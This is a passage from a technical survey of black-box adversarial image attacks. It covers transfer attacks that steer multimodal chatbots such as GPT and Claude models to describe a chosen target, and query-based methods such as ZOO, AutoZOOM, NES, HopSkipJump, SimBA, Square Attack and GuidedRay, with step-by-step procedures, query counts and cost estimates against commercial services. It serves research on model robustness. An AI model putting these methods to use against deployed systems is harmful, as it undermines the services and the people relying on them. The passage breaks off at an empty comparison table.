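For the first two columns, a language model scored how well the victim's description fitted the target, and a similarity score of 0.3 was enough to count as a success. In the last column, the description had to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target image. The attack can therefore usually make the victim describe something like the target, but it conveys all the details much less often. The rates are also uncertain by several points. In a separate test that appears to use the same settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 69% of the time.

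Success depends heavily on the limit. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on three GPT-6 models at 8 levels, but no attack exceeded 20% at 4 levels. Reasoning about the image offered little protection. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected odd visual artefacts but still described the target, and the attack succeeded on 98% of the images.

Other groups have attacked more models or attempted harder tasks. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They filtered fine-grained detail out of the gradient because it tends to be specific to the substitute model. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) looked for a single change that steers any photograph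 towards the same target. On GPT-4o, it reported a success rate for new images 23.7% above that of the best earlier method.

### Do the rates measure the attack or the resemblance?

A high transfer rate may only mean that the substitute resembles the victim, and evidence for this dates back to the first experiments. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but in one of their tests a substitute with the victim's own architecture reached 75.74% transfer, while eight others ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%.

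The gap is wider between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them to one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, suggest that attacks made on convolutional networks exploit a reliance on texture that transformers don't share. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), attacks using the logit loss and a ResNet-50 substitute reached the target class on only 2.7% of images against ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. Attacking many parts of the image at once raised this to 9.2%.

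The choice of substitute also matters for chatbots. When Zhao, Li and colleagues attacked Claude 3.7 using four pairs of encoders as substitutes, the success rate ranged from 5% to 70%. The pair that worked best on Claude worked worst on GPT-4o. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common test with a single undefended ResNet-50 can overestimate transferability, because changing the substitute can produce a high success rate even if the attack is no better.

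One response is to test attacks on victims that don't resemble any substitute. When Zhao, Liu and Larson used substitutes similar to the victim, cross-entropy and the logit loss were almost tied, at 87.7% and 88.1%. Once they removed the overlap in architecture, the logit loss was clearly better, a difference that didn't show up in the easier test.

Another approach is to use more varied substitutes. Zhao, Li and colleagues combined substitutes with different patch sizes and reached success rates of 67% on Claude 3.7 and 99% on GPT-4o. This almost matched the best pair of substitutes on Claude 3.7 and beat every pair on GPT-4o. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that success rises predictably with the number of substitutes, even on victims with different architectures, but that results from small sets depend heavily on which models are chosen.

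An attacker who can query the victim can also adapt the substitutes to it. Papernot and colleagues trained theirs on the victim's labels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) instead searches for the best weights to give 20 existing models (the αᵢ in Liu and colleagues' formula). A successful targeted attack needed only three queries on average.

Resemblance may also be common in practice. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) notes that attacks on image-and-text models rely on the victim having an encoder similar to the substitute's, and the high success rates on several commercial chatbots suggest that many models do. The objection therefore matters less to an attacker, who needs only one substitute that works, than to someone testing a model's security. If a transfer attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the substitute was a poor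 match.

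## Targeted attacks from confidence scores alone

An attacker who sees the victim's confidence scores can optimise the image against the victim directly, without a substitute model. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in August 2017 with ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which optimises a function using only its values, without its gradient. ZOO keeps Carlini and Wagner's l2 objective (squared distance plus c times a margin loss) and replaces the two parts that require access to the model's internals, the logits and the gradient.

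### Log-probabilities instead of logits

ZOO's loss for a target t is

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log F(x′)ᵢ − log F(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where F gives the softmax scores and log is the natural logarithm. In the three-class example the logits are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and the first and third scores are 0.613 and 0.112. Their logarithms are −0.49 and −2.19, so log F₁ − log F₃ = 1.70, which is exactly the difference between the logits. This is no coincidence, because

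log F(x)ₖ = Z(x)ₖ − log Σᵢ exp(Z(x)ᵢ)

The last term is the same for every class (here log 12.06, or 2.49), so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it. With exact scores, ZOO's loss is therefore identical to Carlini and Wagner's.

Chen and colleagues justify the logarithm differently, by noting that one class usually has a far higher score than the rest. In their bagel photograph, doubling the 0.0006% score for "grand piano" hardly changes the gap between its probability and that of "bagel". But the gap between the logarithms falls from 12.0 to 11.3, so the attacker can see that the change to the image helped.

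### Two queries per coordinate

To estimate the gradient, ZOO changes one coordinate at a time, meaning one colour value of one pixel. It submits the image with coordinate i slightly raised and again with it slightly lowered, and computes

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. Take the pixel from the earlier example that raises the first logit at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the third at a rate of 0.3. The two queries give margins of 1.70005 and 1.69995, and dividing the difference by 0.0002 gives the correct gradient, 0.5.

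For a curved function the formula is only approximate, with an error of order h², so halving h cuts the error to about a quarter. Comparing the raised image with the original would take fewer queries, but halving h would then only halve the error. Making h extremely small doesn't help, because rounding errors then become larger than the difference being measured. Chen and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is good enough, since the fast gradient sign method works with only the sign of each gradient.

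The main difficulty is the number of coordinates. An image for Inception-v3 has 268,203, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, a single step of gradient descent takes about an hour and a half, and an attack can need hundreds of steps.

### Rounded, missing and altered scores

These calculations assume exact scores. In the example above, the third class's score differs by less than 0.00001 between the two queries. A service that rounds to four decimal places would usually return the same scores both times, so the estimated gradient would be 0. Occasionally the third score would cross a rounding threshold, and the estimate would jump to about 4.5, nine times the true value. An attacker can use a larger h to make the difference visible, but this makes the formula less accurate.

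Rounding is a bigger problem when the target's score starts near zero. The piano's score of 0.000006 becomes 0 when rounded to four decimals, and Chen and colleagues define the logarithm of 0 as minus infinity. The loss is then infinite for both queries, so the difference between the two losses is meaningless. The same happens when a service leaves the target off its list.

Saving an image to an ordinary file also rounds its pixel values. An h of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so if a service accepts only such files, the raised and lowered versions will usually be the same picture. Against such a service, h would have to be at least one level, or about 0.004. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by running the networks on their own machines.

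Some defences alter the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. If the factor differs by 1% between two queries, a margin of 1.7 shifts by 0.017, which is 170 times the difference the attacker is trying to measure. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) adjusts the scores slightly, in a repeating pattern, so that an attacker who follows the observed loss moves in the wrong direction. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that changing the output preserves the original prediction, while randomly transforming the input can make the model less accurate. However, defences that preserve the label do not protect against an attacker who uses only the label.

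### Making the search affordable

At each iteration, ZOO picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their gradients with 256 queries and updates only those coordinates, instead of estimating the full gradient first. This is coordinate descent, done in batches because a graphics card can process many images at once. The updates use Adam, with separate running averages for each coordinate. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which sets the step length from the function's curvature. Estimating the curvature needs only one extra query for the whole image, but Adam was usually faster and changed the image less.

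Even so, 20,000 iterations would update each coordinate of an Inception-v3 input image only 9.5 times on average. For large images, ZOO therefore optimises a 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarges it smoothly to 299 × 299 before adding it to the photograph. This leaves 3,072 coordinates to optimise, each of which changes a patch of the photograph.

However, such coarse noise may be unable to produce the target label. For difficult attacks, ZOO enlarges the perturbation in stages, starting each from the result of the previous one. In the attack on the bagel photograph, the perturbation grew to 64 × 64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 at iteration 10,000. Each coordinate got an average of about 83 updates in each of the first two stages and 26 in the last.

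From the second stage on, ZOO also uses importance sampling. It divides the perturbation into an 8 × 8 grid, finds the largest change in each region, and samples coordinates from each region in proportion to that change. This concentrates the queries on the main object, since the corners and edges of a photograph usually matter less.

### Results on small images

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are small enough that Chen and colleagues needed neither the reduced perturbation nor importance sampling. They took 100 images from each dataset, skipping any that the network misclassified, and attacked each one nine times, once for each wrong label. The table gives the targeted results.

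| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST mean l2 | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | 100% | 2.01 | 100% | 0.38 |
| ZOO with Adam | 98.9% | 1.99 | 96.8% | 0.40 |
| ZOO with Newton's method | 98.9% | 2.06 | 97.0% | 0.54 |
| Substitute, Carlini-Wagner | 26.7% | 5.27 | 5.3% | 5.74 |
| Substitute, fast gradient sign | 7.5% | not given | 11.5% | not given |

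ZOO came very close to the white-box attack in both success rate and distance. Its average distance on MNIST was slightly lower, but it ran for 3,000 iterations against 1,000 for the white-box attack, and the average excludes the roughly 1% of attacks that failed, which were probably hard ones that would have raised it. The lower distance therefore doesn't show that ZOO found better images. ZOO was also slower, taking 1.6 minutes per attack on MNIST compared with 0.5, and 4.0 minutes on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.2.

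On MNIST, Chen and colleagues also had to replace Carlini and Wagner's tanh change of variables with clipping pixels to the valid range. Most pixels in a digit image are fully black or white, and tanh is almost flat at those values, so the estimated gradients vanished. On CIFAR-10, where fewer pixels are at the extremes, the tanh version converged faster.

The comparison favors the substitutes in one respect, because each had the same architecture as the victim. But the substitute attacker started with 150 images and saw only labels. If the set doubled in each of the five rounds of training, as it does in the original method, the attack used about 4,800 queries. One ZOO run on MNIST could use 768,000 queries for a single value of c, and the search tried up to nine values. The results are good evidence that confidence scores allow targeted attacks where a single substitute mostly fails, but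 they don't show which method works better with the same number of queries.

### ImageNet and the bagel

Chen and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 150 ImageNet photographs, a 32 × 32 perturbation and at most 1,500 iterations. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images with a mean l2 distance of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with a mean of 0.37. Each ZOO attack took about 20 minutes and up to 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient would have needed.

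Chen and colleagues report a targeted attack on only one ImageNet image, a bagel. They picked it because their untargeted attack had failed on it, and chose "grand piano" as an especially difficult target. They ran the attack for 20,000 iterations, which took about 260 minutes, and then repeated it with one technique removed at a time.

| Version | First success (iteration) | Final l2 distance | Final objective |
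|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| Without enlarging in stages | never | none | 62.4 |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| Without resetting Adam | 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |

The attack succeeded only when it enlarged the perturbation in stages. Without this, the final objective was 62.4. Since c was 10, the piano logit was still up to 6.2 below the highest, about half the starting margin of 12.0. With importance sampling, the attack first succeeded 2,176 iterations (about 557,000 queries) earlier. Some of that difference could be luck, since the attack picks coordinates at random.

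After the attack first succeeds, Adam's running averages still contain old gradients that push towards the target, so it keeps raising the target's score when it should be shrinking the change to the image. Resetting the averages at that point reduced the final distance from the original image by about 1.6%.

The final distance of 3.43 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 1.7 brightness levels. The top label, piano, scored just over 0.6%, far below the minimum that Amazon's labelling service displays by default.

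One success on a deliberately hard image proves that a targeted attack of this kind is possible on a large network, but a single result can't establish how often the attack works. Images that resist untargeted attacks also aren't necessarily the hardest to attack when the goal is a particular target class.

Chen and colleagues report iterations and minutes but not queries. At 256 queries per iteration, the first success took about 3.9 million queries (15,227 × 256), and the full run took 5.12 million. Reaching the first success would cost about $9,400 at Clarifai's price of $2.40 per thousand queries, and would take more than ten years on a service with a limit of 1,000 queries a day. ZOO is much more practical for someone who has the model on their own hardware but can't see inside it, since the whole run then takes an afternoon.

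### What AutoZOOM changed

A daily limit on queries gives less protection when an attack needs fewer of them, and the number needed soon fell. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), whose team included four of ZOO's five authors, kept ZOO's loss and squared l2 distance but replaced its coordinate-wise estimate. AutoZOOM shifts all the coordinates at once in a random direction and compares the loss with that of the unshifted image. It uses the difference to decide how far to move along that direction, and whether to move forwards or backwards. This takes two queries per step instead of 256.

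AutoZOOM also offers two ways to turn a small perturbation into a full-sized one. One is ZOO's smooth enlargement. The other is the decoder, or second half, of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The decoder's output is meant to resemble natural image patterns, which may be more useful for an attack than smooth blobs. The attacker has to train the autoencoder beforehand on other images, but this requires no queries to the classifier under attack.

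Tu and colleagues also ran the larger targeted test that the ZOO paper lacked. They attacked 50 ImageNet photographs, again on Inception-v3, with random targets from a pool of ten classes. The last column gives their measure of change per pixel when an attack first succeeded.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries to first success | Change per pixel (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 | 0.43 |
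| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 1.72 |
| AutoZOOM with smooth enlargement | 100% | 14,229 | 1.26 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 1.36 |

ZOO works on images other than the bagel, though it failed on about a quarter of the images within 5.12 million queries. AutoZOOM succeeded on every image with less than 1% of the queries. At Clarifai's price, an average AutoZOOM attack would cost about $34. A query limit that seems low enough to stop one attack can therefore be far too high to stop the next.

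On ImageNet, AutoZOOM's autoencoder saved only 5% of queries compared with smooth enlargement, but on CIFAR-10 it saved more than half, from 624 queries to 259 at one setting. Using a low-resolution perturbation mattered far more than how AutoZOOM enlarged it. At ImageNet's full resolution, AutoZOOM didn't succeed within 200,000 queries.

Most of the reduction in queries came from the random directions, and part probably came from longer steps. For every two queries, AutoZOOM moves all 3,072 coordinates of the perturbation, while ZOO moves one. This gets the image to the target sooner but changes it about three times as much on the measure in the table. Tu and colleagues also compare the attacks at a fixed level of change, where AutoZOOM still needs over 99% fewer queries. But they set that level at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, nearly five times ZOO's average, so the comparison doesn't show that AutoZOOM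 can match ZOO's smaller changes with the same reduction in queries.

AutoZOOM uses a single random direction per step until it reaches the target, then averages over several to reduce the change to the image. The gains levelled off at four directions. The gradient estimate from a single direction is very rough. The error bound that Tu and colleagues prove allows a typical error about twice as long as the gradient, which is worse than guessing zero every time, so the bound can't explain why the attack works. It probably works because the errors point in different directions from step to step and mostly cancel out, while the useful part of each estimate adds up.

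Later attacks on large inputs also use random directions instead of coordinate-wise estimates. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks software that reads text from document images, does so on the grounds that coordinate-wise estimates are too inefficient at full resolution.

### A test problem for optimisers

Researchers in zeroth-order optimisation have adopted the black-box attack as a standard test for new algorithms because it has thousands of variables and a clear criterion for success, and queries to a small network are fast. Many of their papers use "ZOO" to mean the whole field rather than the 2017 attack.

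In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) test ZoAR, an optimiser that reuses the results of recent queries, by attacking an MNIST network. ZoAR cut the average number of iterations to the first success from 6,530 to 1,100 with an Adam-type update rule called ZO-AdaMM, and from 2,330 to 856 with a newer rule, R-AdaZO.

*Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) had tested R-AdaZO in the same way a few months earlier. R-AdaZO needed about 2,900 iterations on an MNIST image and ZO-AdaMM needed 15,500, a factor of 5.3. Qiu and colleagues say they follow that paper's set-up, but the factor in their baseline figures is 2.8. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between papers, and a speedup on MNIST is only a rough guide to the speedup elsewhere.

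Some groups use larger images. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports a 78% success rate on 100 ImageNet photographs, compared with 47% for a close predecessor that changed the images by a similar amount.

The loss also varies. *ZOBA* (2026) keeps the log-probabilities and κ. *Obtaining Lower Query Complexities through Lightweight Zeroth-Order Proximal Gradient Algorithms* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses raw prediction scores without a logarithm. If those scores are probabilities, this is close to the loss with which Carlini and Wagner's attack reached only 44% of its targets on MNIST. *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (Dang and Li, 2026) takes the tanh variable, a margin between logits and a squared l2 penalty from the 2016 attack. A strict black box wouldn't reveal logits, but exact log-probabilities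 would give the same margin.

Dang and Li also change the task by having five clients, each with its own share of the images, jointly search for one perturbation that makes the network misclassify a whole class of CIFAR-10 images. Any wrong label counts as success, as in the MNIST test of Qiu and colleagues. Progress on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how many queries a targeted attack now needs.

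*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) proposes using such attacks to benchmark global optimisers, which look for the best solution overall rather than the best one nearby. The usual benchmarks use formulas, some of them from the 1970s, with at most 1,000 variables. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, and a standard ImageNet crop has 150,528.

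A benchmark of this kind is useful only if the problem has many local optima. To show that it does, Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search many times with different random seeds and got different perturbations. But their search raises random coordinates until the label changes and then shrinks the changes one by one. Even on a linear classifier, where the smallest l2 change is easy to compute, it would find different perturbations depending on which coordinates it tried first. The variation may therefore come partly from the search rather than the problem.

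## Attacks with fewer queries or only a label

AutoZOOM reduced the number of queries for a targeted ImageNet attack from millions to about 14,000, but it still needed the scores of all 1,000 classes. A month earlier, in April 2018, Ilyas and colleagues had reached a similar query count and also attacked classifiers that return less information. Their three settings were limited queries (every score, but a cap on the number of images submitted), partial information (the scores of the top k classes only) and label only (the top k labels in order, without scores). They tested the last two with k = 1.

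### Gradients from random directions

For the limited-query setting they used natural evolution strategies (NES), another zeroth-order method. Let F(x) be the target's score for image x. NES raises the average of F over random noise around x, because the gradient of this average has a form that needs only values of F:

∇ E[F(x + σu)] = (1/σ) · E[F(x + σu) · u]

Here u is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each colour value, σ sets the size of the noise (0.001 in their tests), and E stands for the average over all possible u. To estimate the right-hand side, the attacker draws m random directions and submits the image shifted both ways along each:

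ĝ = (1/2mσ) · Σᵢ ( F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ) · uᵢ

The pairing removes much of the noise. Suppose the target's score is 0.5 and rises at a rate of 0.2 along a direction u. Two queries, one a step of 0.001 forward along u and one the same step back, return 0.5002 and 0.4998. The first query alone would give an estimate of 0.5002/0.001, or about 500 times u, nearly all of which comes from the score rather than its slope. The paired difference gives 0.2 times u.

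The attack used 50 noisy images, in 25 pairs, for each estimate. It then moved every colour value by a fixed step in the direction of the estimate's sign and clipped the result to within 0.05 of the original image.

With 50 queries, ZOO measures the slopes of 25 colour values almost exactly and moves those 25. NES estimates the slopes of all 268,203 very roughly and moves them all. If every value affects the target's score equally strongly, about 50.4% of them move the right way. That is some 2,000 more than move the wrong way, so the step raises the target's score about 80 times as much as moving 25 values correctly by the same amount. The random directions help because an l-infinity limit allows the attacker to move every value as far as any one of them, not because they extract more information per query. This advantage disappears under l2, where every moved value adds to the distance.

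On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets, the attack succeeded against Inception-v3 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. That many queries would cost about $28 at Clarifai's price.

### Starting from the target class

When the classifier returns only its top score, an attacker who starts from the original photograph cannot see the target class's score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the target class and altered it to look more like the original.

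1. Take a photograph that the classifier gives the target label, and clip it so that no colour value is more than 0.5 from the original image.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target's score with NES and take a step that raises it. If the target drops off the list, try a shorter step.
3. Tighten the limit slightly, which pulls the image towards the original. If no step keeps the target on the list, loosen the limit again and tighten it more slowly from then on.
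4. Repeat until the limit reaches 0.05 and the target is the top label.

The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Ilyas and colleagues also tried it on Google Cloud Vision, which returned an unpredictable number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities. They started with a picture of a dog and ended with what looks like a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single image, and they allowed changes of up to 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests.

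Without any scores, the attack used a substitute: it added slight random noise to 50 copies of the image and measured how many kept the target label. An image deep inside the target's region almost always keeps its label, while one near the edge often loses it, so the survival rate rises and falls much like a score. The rest of the attack stays the same, but each score now takes 50 queries. This accounts for nearly all of the increase in the median, which rose 54-fold to 2.7 million queries, or about $6,500 at Clarifai's price. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images.

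### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues had published four months earlier, also starts from an image of the target class but uses no substitute for the score. It takes a random walk in which each step moves the image in a random direction at a constant distance from the original, then slightly closer to the original. If the classifier still gives the target label, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back to the previous one.

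The attack sets its step lengths by trial. Over short distances the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, so about half of all short sideways steps should keep the target label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for this approximation, and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way and stops when their length is close to zero.

In one example, the attack turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person saw only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. When run to convergence, the attack came close to white-box quality. On VGG-19 with random targets, its typical l2 distance was about 1.3 times that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. But convergence took an average of 1.2 million queries per image in an untargeted test on ResNet-50.

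Much of this cost comes from rejected steps, which tell the attacker something about the boundary that the Boundary Attack then ignores. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used these failures to estimate a gradient. Their attack repeats three operations:

1. Search along the line from the current image to the original for the point where the label changes, halving the interval each time, and stop just on the target's side.
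2. Shift this image slightly in B random directions u_b, and record φ_b = +1 if the label is still the target and −1 if not. The average of φ_b · u_b estimates the direction that leads most directly into the target's region.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the image has the target label.

The estimate works only near the boundary, because elsewhere all the answers are the same. Even after the search, the image lies slightly on the target's side, so more than half of the shifts usually keep the label. If 60 out of 100 do, the average answer is +0.2. To make the estimate less noisy, the attack subtracts this average from each answer, so a success counts as 0.8 and a failure as −1.2.

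The table gives the median l2 distance from the original after a given number of queries, with a ResNet as the victim.

| Images and target | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, random | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
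| ImageNet, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, random | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, random | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump is much faster in every row, but targeted attacks on large photographs remain hard. After 20,000 queries its distance is still 10.95, equivalent to changing every colour value by about seven brightness levels. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.96 for a random target on Inception-v3. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that targeted attacks are hard partly because starting from an arbitrary photograph of the target class may lead to a poor local minimum.

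### Search without a gradient estimate

Other attackers skip the estimate and try changes, keeping those that help. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, which needs fewer than 20 lines of code. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set and adds a step of 0.2 along it. If the target's score rises, SimBA keeps the change. If not, it subtracts the step instead, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. This takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction. Because the directions are at right angles and SimBA never uses one twice, the l2 distance after T steps is at most 0.2 × √T, or 20 after 10,000 steps.

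In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. Another version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth wave patterns that spread over the whole image. On a test photograph, 98% of the wave patterns lowered the original label's score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single colour values. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried to improve on the wave patterns with directions computed from other networks' gradients, but did no better. Wave patterns may therefore be close to the best that a search through one fixed set of directions can achieve.

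On a ResNet-50, SimBA reached random ImageNet targets for all 1,000 test images, with an average of 7,899 queries and a mean l2 distance of 9.53. Guo and colleagues also ran NES on this model, and it succeeded 98.7% of the time, with an average of 20,614 queries and a mean distance of 11.39. The comparison somewhat favors SimBA, because NES was designed for l-infinity and does not minimize l2 distance.

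SimBA-DCT, which perturbs images with smooth patterns, had a lower median query count than SimBA (4,854 against 7,038) but a higher mean (8,824), and it failed to produce the target class on a few images even after 60,000 queries.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed a search for attackers with a fixed budget. Under l-infinity it works as follows:

1. Shift every colour value by the full limit, up or down, in vertical stripes one pixel wide.
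2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose up or down at random and shift the whole square that way, again by the full limit.
3. Submit the image, and keep the new square if the margin loss has fallen.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

Each attempt uses one query. The change to almost every value is always at its limit, which is where successful l-infinity changes usually end up. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, while SimBA can't undo a bad step. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares and stripes because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them.

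Guessing can compete with estimating a gradient, partly because an estimate takes many queries. NES uses 50 before it changes the image, and Square Attack would have tried 50 changes by then. Estimates also depend on tiny differences between scores, which rounding or a defence can destroy, whereas a search makes large changes and uses only whether the score went up or down. Guo and colleagues add that when the boundary is close, the exact direction hardly matters. Much of the remaining success comes from the choice of patterns, since squares and waves are based on knowledge of what networks respond to.

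According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation does better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change, and search does better when the change only has to stay within a fixed limit, especially an l-infinity limit.

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) combine the two ideas in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. Their method, RIBA, trains a tiny network during each attack to predict which changes will work, and uses its predictions to choose the next query. They compared RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Any wrong label counted as a success, no value could change by more than 0.05, and each attack was limited to 10,000 queries.

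| Attack | Inception-v3, success | Mean queries | Median | ViT-B/16, success | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

After seven years, Square Attack still has the lowest mean query count on both networks. Its median on Inception-v3 is so low that the stripes and the first few squares must often be enough for the attack to succeed. They help less on the vision transformer, where RIBA has the lower median. RIBA also needed fewer queries on the hardest 5% of the Inception-v3 images, averaging 2,069 against Square Attack's 2,779.

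### Class drift

An untargeted attack that only lowers the original label's score doesn't control which class gains. Tariolle and Yger (2026) argue in *Opportunistic Target Selection* that such an attack wastes queries by drifting from one wrong class to another. Their method, OTS, runs the attack briefly, then makes the leading wrong class its fixed target. Any wrong label still counts as a success.

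They applied three attacks to five ImageNet networks in three modes: untargeted, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target, the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached. They ran each combination on 100 images, for 4,500 runs in total. No colour value could change by more than 8 levels. SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 iterations, and Bandits, a successor to NES that reuses information from earlier steps, had 5,000. The table gives success rates without and with OTS.

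| Network | SimBA | Square Attack (cross-entropy) | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% → 78% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 49% → 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% → 70% | 81% → 94% | 25% → 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% → 52% | 100% → 100% | 28% → 24% |

OTS made a large difference on ResNet-50, coming within a point of the oracle, but it did not help Bandits. Tariolle and Yger suggest that Bandits' gradient estimates already keep the attack moving in one direction. On two networks trained to resist attacks, OTS made no significant difference, because attacks on nearly every image either succeeded within 100 iterations or never did.

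Square Attack normally uses the margin loss, but the OTS experiments used cross-entropy instead to create the problem that OTS addresses. With the margin loss, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of the ResNet-50 images with or without OTS, since that loss already raises the score of the strongest rival class at every step. SimBA sees every class's score, so it could compute the same margin from log-probabilities, as ZOO does. This contradicts the OTS paper's claim that a change of loss can't replace OTS because the margin requires logits. OTS is therefore most useful as an explanation of why the margin loss works so well.

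The choice of target strongly affects the success rate. When Tariolle and Yger fixed a random wrong class as the target instead of the leading one, success on ResNet-50 fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, well below the untargeted rates. An attacker who needs one particular label usually faces this harder task.

### Targeted attacks from labels in 2026

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hardest case, in which the attacker must reach a chosen class and sees only the predicted label. Its attack raises or lowers every colour value by the same amount, r. It first looks for a pattern of increases and decreases that produces the target label at some r, then adjusts the pattern until a small r is enough.

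GuidedRay takes its patterns from a photograph of the target class. A pattern goes up wherever the photograph is brighter than the original image and down wherever it is darker. Because it doesn't record how much brighter or darker, following it may never lead to the target class. On ImageNet, only 10.1% of such patterns did, compared with 0.5% of patterns from photographs of other classes. GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of the photograph by rotating it, cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise, and tests each resulting pattern with one query. Once a pattern works, the existing method Ray Search flips it in ever smaller blocks and keeps every flip that reduces r.

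Yuan, Shen and colleagues compared it with five earlier label-only attacks, using 1,000 images per dataset and random targets. The table includes the two strongest of these earlier attacks at 5,000 queries.

| Images and limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
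| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | Tangent | 14.7% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 33.3% |

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 allows changes of 51 brightness levels, which are easy to see and four times as large as Ilyas and colleagues allowed. Even so, most attacks failed. The main obstacle seems to be finding a first pattern, because success at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4% with 30 photographs of the target class instead of one. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay reached a success rate of 5.7%, and no other method exceeded 1.3%.

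### Comparing the attacks

The table lists ImageNet results for each method. Where a cell gives a distance rather than a limit, the attack either tried to reduce the distance or stopped once it had the label.

| Attack | Output needed | Goal | Distance | Queries | Success | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
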